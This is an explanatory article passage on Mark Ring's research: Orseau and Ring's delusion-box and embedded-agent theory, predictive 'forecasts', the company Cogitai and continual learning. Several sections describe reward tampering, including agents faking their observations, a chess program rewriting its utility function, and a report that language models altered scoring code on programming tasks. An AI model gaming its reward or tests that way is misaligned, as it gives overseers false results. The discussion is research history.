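A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argued that some environments could still deceive reward- and prediction-seekers any number of times. These agents' behaviour eventually becomes predictable there, so the environment can forge the actions they would have taken. A knowledge-seeker is less predictable, and Orseau and Ring argued that no environment could fool it more than a finite number of times.

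They also proved that choosing at random can beat any fixed rule. In their example, the environment keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state. The environment records the agent's second action and from then on rewards only actions that differ from it. An agent that follows a fixed rule repeats the same action each time its memory is reset, so it never earns a reward. With two possible actions, an agent that tosses a coin earns the reward about half the time.

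In their joint work, Ring and Orseau come closest to a general view of AI safety at the end of the paper. They wrote that their 2011 results had "painted a rather grim picture" of how far anyone could predict or control theoretically optimal agents. They added that changing an agent's memory, along with giving it a goal or a reward, might be a particularly effective way to change its behaviour. None of the four papers discusses government policy or estimates when powerful agents might exist.

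*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) removes the agent's last protection from its environment. Shane Legg had defined an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Stuart Russell had defined the best program for a particular computer with limited time and memory. Both definitions treat the agent as separate from its environment. Orseau and Ring proposed a measure for embedded agents, whose code, memory and computation are part of the environment.

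Let πₜ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at time t. The value of a history of such contents is:

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ P(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The sum runs over everything the agent's part of the world might contain next, and γₜ is the weight on utility at time t. Unlike the formula for a universal agent, this one has no separate actions or observations, and no maximum over the agent's choices. The agent's decisions are part of what the world computes. The only choice in the formula is made once, by the designers, who pick the starting program π₁ with the highest value among all programs up to a certain length.

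Orseau and Ring gave an example from the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off according to the state of their eight neighbours. The agent is a square of cells containing a pattern they called its "heart", and the utility is 1 for as long as the heart lasts. Moving patterns called gliders can arrive from outside and destroy it. The best starting square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest. That square may have to detect and avoid gliders, but its code need not include survival as a goal.

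Nobody can use the formula to build an agent, because it requires the probability, P, of everything the world might do to the agent's code. Orseau and Ring acknowledged that "we greatly lack insight" into P. In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard called the framework elegant but objected that it can't be the basis of a solution, because it includes no way to work out P from what an agent observes.

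### Replies and later work

Hibbard had also proposed a solution to the delusion box problem in 2012. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker cheats because its utility depends only on its observations, so he suggested calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead. In the maze, such an agent would value having food in its cell, as judged by its model, rather than seeing food. Its model would include the box, so it would gain nothing by faking its observations.

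The proposal requires an accurate model. On his web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replied that an agent without one will have much simpler problems than wireheading. He gave the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. That is a fair answer for very capable agents, but designers still have the difficult job of identifying "food" in a model that the agent has built for itself.

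Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, returned to the question of when an agent will damage itself. Using a model they described as similar to Orseau and Ring's, they concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees how a change to itself will affect its later behaviour and judges the future by its current utility function. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug allowing it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A program that judged the future by the new function would make the change, but one that used its current function would not, because it would foresee that it would stop winning at chess.

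Orseau and Ring's first self-modifying agent already meets both conditions, so it has no reason to harm itself. The Simpleton Gambit still works on it because the environment reads its code and rewards the agent for changing it. Everitt and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the agent's self-modifications cannot affect what it perceives, so their result is compatible with the gambit.

In 2019 Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues distinguished two kinds of reward tampering. An agent can alter the process that calculates its reward, or the information that goes into that process, as it does with a delusion box. A fix for one may not fix the other. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR reported that leading language models had sometimes raised their scores on programming tasks by tampering with the scoring code instead of solving the problem.

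Other theorists have built on the delusion box as an established result. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) cites Ring and Orseau for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking". This slightly overstates their argument, in which the agent hijacks its reward only if it has access to a delusion box and is confident enough that the box is there.

The 2012 work on embedding has had a more scattered influence. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a similar model to study agents that change their code only after proving something about the consequences. Such an agent can become inconsistent and approve obviously bad changes if it trusts its own reasoning too much, and it may reject obviously good ones if it trusts that reasoning too little. It faces this problem because it has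 to reason about its successors itself. Orseau and Ring had avoided the problem by defining the best agent from the outside, as the starting program with the highest value.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes universal agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. It draws more on Hutter's AIXI and Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's 2019 account of embedded agency than on Ring's papers with Orseau. Its main subject is how similar agents can learn to cooperate, and tampering is a minor topic.

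For the problem of exploration, though, Meulemans and colleagues cite a 2010 paper that Orseau wrote without Ring. An agent convinced that any change of behaviour would be disastrous never tries one, and so never learns whether it was right. Ring and Orseau's survival agent can have the same problem. If an action once led the environment to delete the agent's code for a single step, the agent may avoid that action forever, even if the action has since become harmless.

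Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues connect this work to Ring's thesis in *The World Is Bigger!* (2025). They object that earlier work on universal agents, including the embedded version, did not consider learning with limited capacity. Orseau and Ring did restrict an embedded agent to the resources its world provides, but they defined the best starting program without studying how it would learn within those limits.

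Lewandowski and colleagues start from the fact that an embedded agent is always smaller than the world that contains it. They propose an objective called interactivity, which favours behaviour that keeps becoming more complex but remains predictable from the agent's past experience. Under this objective, an agent of any size does worse if it stops learning. In their experiments, standard deep neural networks had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while simpler linear ones sustained more of it as they grew.

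## Knowledge built from predictions, and the company Cogitai, 2013 to 2026

In *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, Ring (2021) wrote that CHILD, the agent from his thesis, could stack its skills in any number of levels, but that it was unclear whether those levels could represent much abstract knowledge, such as the layout of a house. The paper is a preprint not listed in his dblp entry, and nearly all of its text dates from about 2013. It grew out of work with Richard Sutton that began in 2004.

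Ring proposed building knowledge out of predictions. He argued that "my keys are in my pocket" amounts to a prediction that if I put my hand in my pocket, I will feel my keys. He generalized this into the hypothesis that all knowledge is private and reduces to predictions about what a person or machine would sense after acting in some way. In the older approach, people wrote facts down as symbols. CYC, a very large project of that kind, once asked visitors to its website to confirm that most canes are heavier than most bed pillows. Ring thought CYC lacked the experience of picking things up, which makes this question easy for people.

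### The parts of a forecast

Forecast is Ring's nickname for a general value function, a learned prediction of what will follow if the agent behaves in a given way. Ordinary value estimates predict reward. A forecast can predict anything the agent is able to measure, and it has five parts. Three of them describe the behaviour, which reinforcement learning researchers call an option:

- π, the policy the agent follows;
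- I, the situations in which the behaviour can start;
- β, the chance of stopping in each situation.

The other two describe the quantity to predict:

- c, a value the agent adds up at every step;
- z, a value it adds once, when the behaviour stops.

The forecast for a situation s is the expected total:

f(s) = E[c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ₋₁ + zₖ | π, β, s]

E is the average over everything that might happen, the agent is in s at step 1, and k is the step at which the behaviour stops. One of Ring's examples is the number of steps to the nearest wall. The behaviour is to face the wall and walk until reaching it, c is 1 for each forward step, and z is 0. For an agent that already faces the wall from three steps away, the forecast is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3. Another example is the chance of scoring a basket from the current spot. c is always 0, and z is 1 if the ball goes through the net and 0 if it doesn't,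 so the forecast is the probability of scoring.

Neither example requires the agent to know exactly when the behaviour will end. Ring thought such predictions were much closer to what people need than the one-step predictions common in robotics. A driver pulling out into traffic wants to know the chance of a crash and has little use for predicting what they will see a tenth of a second later.

The agent learns a forecast much as it learns Q-values. After each step it compares its old estimate with a target, which is z if the behaviour has just stopped and otherwise c plus the new estimate. Suppose the agent thought the wall was five steps away and, after one step, thinks it is three. The target is 1 + 3 = 4, so the agent lowers its old estimate. Nobody has to label data. The agent can also learn about one behaviour while doing something else, because a step towards the wall is evidence about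 the wall even if the agent is heading for the kitchen. An agent with a great many forecasts could hardly learn them all otherwise. Ring pointed to Horde, a system that had trained thousands of forecasts at once.

Forecasts can also build on one another. Ring imagined a home robot that forecasts the chance that it could recharge itself where it stands. The robot can use that estimate as an input to its other forecasts. It can also predict what the estimate would be after it turned or rolled forward. Or it can learn a behaviour that maximises the chance of recharging, which takes it to the charger, and then predict how many steps that behaviour would need.

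### Tests in 2005 and 2013

In 2005 Rafols, Ring, Sutton and Tanner tested a simpler form of the idea on a navigation task in a small grid. They described the agent's situation by what it would observe after various short sequences of actions. The agent learned much faster than either one with a separate table entry for every position or one that relied on its recent history. This is probably because places where the same actions have the same results can share an entry, so the agent can apply what it learns in one corner to the others.

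In *Better Generalization with Forecasts* (2013), Schaul and Ring compared forecasts with predictive state representations, an earlier method that predicts what will follow particular sequences of actions. They generated sets of forecasts and fed them into a simple linear program that estimated values. The forecasts led to better value estimates than the earlier method and generalised better to parts of the world the agent had not seen. This is evidence that forecasts make good building blocks, but it leaves largely open whether an agent can build them up through many layers.

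During the same period, Ring and Schaul also worked on how an agent should organise its behaviours. Their "Motmap" places similar behaviours near each other on a two-dimensional map. It was inspired by the brain's motor cortex, where neighbouring areas seem to control similar movements. Ring listed the Motmap, along with forecasts, as his more recent work.

### Twelve layers, from a fingertip to a floor plan

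In the 2021 paper, Ring addressed the question of many layers with a thought experiment. He designed a robot and its world on paper, then worked out by hand what the robot could know if its knowledge consisted only of predictions.

The robot is a cylinder on wheels. It has a camera with a 30-degree field of view and a finger with a touch sensor at the tip. It can roll forward, roll backward, turn 30 degrees left or right, or extend its finger. Its world is a flat surface with houses, rooms, doorways and some round obstacles, and the robot starts with no information about any of them. Ring shuffled the camera's pixels so that their order would not reveal that they form an image. These raw senses and actions are layer zero. Every forecast in the layers above is ultimately about a single bit, the touch sensor's reading.

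The forecast in layer 1, T, is the reading the robot would get if it extended its finger now. The behaviour is "extend finger", which stops immediately, so c is 0 and z is the sensor's reading. Layer 2 has two forecasts, one for what T would be after a left turn and one for what it would be after a right turn. In layer 3 Ring repeated the step until the robot had twelve forecasts arranged around it like the numbers on a clock. The forecast at two o'clock, for instance, predicts what the forecast at one o'clock would be after a right turn.

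If the robot faces a wall and turns right once, the wall is now at eleven o'clock. The robot can work this out from its previous forecasts even if the camera shows nothing helpful. Because those forecasts are among its inputs, they act as a memory and let it deal with hidden state.

Layer 4 contains the first behaviour that the robot has to learn, which is to turn on the spot until T is high. A new forecast, Touch Adjacent, predicts what T will be when the robot stops turning. Informally, it predicts whether the robot could turn and touch something beside it. This forecast is more abstract than the earlier ones because the number of turns is no longer fixed.

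Despite its name, the Touch Adjacent forecast depends on how far the robot would have to turn as well as on whether something is there. The behaviour has a 10% chance of stopping early at each step, which encourages the robot to take the shortest way round. A robot with its back to a wall needs six turns, so even with exact knowledge of the wall's position, its probability of completing them is only 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. With a 1% chance of stopping early, it would be 0.94.

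In layer 5 the robot predicts how many steps it could roll forward before Touch Adjacent became high. This is a kind of distance measured in the robot's own steps, so a robot with smaller wheels or on thicker carpet would need more of them. Layer 6 extends the prediction to all twelve directions.

So far the robot can't tell a wall from a pillar. In layer 7 it predicts how long it could keep rolling forward while the distance at three o'clock stayed within a narrow range, with c equal to 1 for each step. The distance soon leaves that range beside a pillar, but not beside a wall. The behaviour again has at least a 10% chance of stopping at each step, so the forecast can never exceed 1/0.1 = 10 steps. A value close to 10 means roughly that there is a long wall on the robot's right. In full, it means that the robot could keep rolling for some time and still be able to turn right three times,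 roll a little way, turn to face whatever was there, extend its finger and feel something.

In layers 8 and 9 the robot estimates how far it is from a wall, first overall and then in every direction. In layer 10 a room is a place with walls near enough in front, behind and on both sides. Its area is the free space from left to right multiplied by the free space from front to back, and the middle of a hallway is a spot with little free space from left to right and a lot from front to back. In layer 11 a doorway is a place where the robot could touch something close by on its left and right, and where rolling a short way forward would bring it into a room. Ring only sketched layer 12, in which the robot would tell a kitchen from a living room by which rooms it could reach from each, and tell houses apart by their floor plans.

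By the end, Ring had defined 47 forecasts, 13 behaviours beyond the five basic actions, and 13 short formulas that he called aliases. The aliases are important because they include room, hallway and doorway. They combine forecasts with chosen thresholds, and Ring could write them because he already knew what a room was. He acknowledged this but considered it fair, because he was asking only whether forecasts could represent such knowledge. He also gave the robot a perfect learning program and as much experience as each layer required.

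On those terms, Ring makes a good case that predictions about one fingertip can represent the layout of a house. His larger hypothesis, about all knowledge, has much less support. He wrote only that it was "not inconceivable" that forecasts could one day represent mathematical and historical facts.

The thought experiment also leaves out how an agent would find the right forecasts by itself. Ring called the choice of quantities and behaviours worth predicting "still an open question". He thought it was too early to try the whole scheme on a robot, and noted that even a simulation would need an "as-yet-unknown method" for creating new forecasts.

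Accuracy alone would be a poor basis for choosing predictions, because an agent that kept the forecasts that most often came true would collect dull ones. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent sets its delusion box to something monotonous for the same reason. Kearney (2023) argued in a doctoral thesis for judging predictions by their usefulness. In Kearney's method, the agent adjusts what it predicts using feedback from the part of it that chooses actions. Agents using this method found predictions that resolved hidden state. Ring's robot could also resolve hidden state, but only because he had designed its forecasts to do so.

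### Cogitai and Sony

While the paper was still unpublished, Ring tried to turn continual learning into a business as chief executive of Cogitai, which he founded with Peter Stone and Satinder Singh Baveja. Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin whose robot soccer teams had won many championships, was president. Baveja, of the University of Michigan, was chief scientist.

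On 17 May 2016 Sony announced that it had invested in Cogitai and that the two would work together on "deep reinforcement learning with prediction technology". They did not disclose the amount. SBS, citing Japanese economic newspapers, reported that Sony expected to take a 20% stake and wanted products on the market within three years.

In its announcement, Cogitai (2016) quoted Ring as saying that simple skills would support more complex ones in "a powerful cycle of never-ending self-improvement". He admitted that experts had never considered this feasible in the near term, but said his team could see a way to do it. Stone promised "a safety-first path" and cooperation with specialists in safety and ethics, but gave no details. In January 2017 Cogitai hired Peter Wurman, a co-founder of the warehouse robot company Kiva Systems, to run its engineering (Cogitai, 2017). Ring said he looked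 forward to Wurman's help in putting the company's algorithms on robots.

Cogitai's product, an online service called Continua, followed in February 2019. Robotics and Automation News (2019) listed vehicles, video games, building management and customer-service bots among its possible uses. In an interview for BigDATAwire's *Putting Continual Learning on AI's Map* (2019), Ring explained that Continua's learning agent chose an action and sent it to the customer's system, which carried it out and sent back the result. The agent then adjusted its choices to raise whatever measure of performance the customer had set.

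That is ordinary reinforcement learning, sold as a service. The customer supplied the task, whereas Ring's continual learner has no final task. He drew a similar distinction in the BigDATAwire interview, saying that continual learning goes "one step further" because the system keeps the skills it has learned and builds on them, and that this requires "a completely different framework". It isn't clear from the interview how much of that framework Continua already had.

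Cogitai seems to have stopped operating separately later that year. In the 2021 paper, Ring thanked his colleagues there for the years 2016 to 2019. In November 2019, Sony (2019) announced a new research organisation, Sony AI, with Stone in charge of its American site. In the newspaper article *UT professor to lead new Sony AI division*, Carlson quoted Stone praising "the team that will become Sony AI U.S.", which suggests the team already existed. Wurman became Sony AI's deputy president, and in *Sights on AI* (Sony AI, 2025) he recalled that his job at Cogitai "eventually led me to Sony".

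Sony most likely took over Cogitai and much of its staff, but it does not appear to have announced a purchase, its date or a position for Ring. His last documented role is chief executive of Cogitai in February 2019.

Continua is also the only product with a clear connection to Ring. Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony AI's program for racing in the video game Gran Turismo, beat four of the world's best players in October 2021 and later became a permanent part of the game. Wurman led the project. But Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) traces the program to experiments that began around 2016 in Sony's own research centre, and mentions neither Ring nor Cogitai, so there is no basis for crediting him with it.

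Some of Cogitai's work is recorded in patents. Patent Leaderboard's *Mark Ring* lists US patent 11443229, on continual learning in an artificial agent, granted in September 2022, and 12354027, on "an intelligent artificial agent", granted in July 2025. Singh Baveja is a co-inventor on both and Stone on the second. A 2018 patent by Ring and Schaul, on building "predictive knowledge structures" from experience, has the title most closely related to forecasts. The list may combine several people, because it also credits a Mark Ring with a reversible canoe seat.

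The 2025 patent has the same title, *Method And System For An Intelligent Artificial Agent*, as an application that Cogitai filed on 3 April 2018, and probably grew out of it. The application's first claim, as filed, covers a way of teaching an agent a goal by example. A trainer decides what counts as success, then gives the agent a positive signal when it succeeds and a negative one when it fails. The program works out which features of the situation matter. For example, a trainer might say "yes" when a robot is docked at its charger and "no" when it isn't, until the program picks out contact with the charger and ignores the colour of the wall. The granted claim may be narrower, since patent examiners often require changes.

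### Continual learning in 2026

Several new companies are pursuing continual learning, including Sutton and Khurram Javed's Oak Lab. In 2025 Sutton presented an architecture called OaK, for "options and knowledge", which has much in common with Ring's layers. The agent picks out features of its experience, learns a behaviour for reaching each one, and learns to predict where each behaviour will lead. The agent itself must make the choices that Ring made by hand.

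Nobody has yet built the kind of agent Ring described in 1994. In the 2025 version of their monograph, Kumar and colleagues still called the design of agents that develop ever more sophisticated skills "a long-standing challenge". Sony AI has not solved it either. It later reported that one of its scientists, Harm van Seijen, said in August 2025 that agents need to adapt as people do and "not retrain from scratch every time the environment changes".

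Success would also create a safety problem. Developers can now make safety training one of the last stages of training before they release a language model. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model that kept learning after release would remove this advantage, because its goals and values could change. For instance, an agent might revise its goals as it reasoned about them, or pick up new ones from a memory it shares with other copies.

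Ring does not seem to have joined this debate. Apart from the two patents, he has no known publications or public statements since the 2021 paper.
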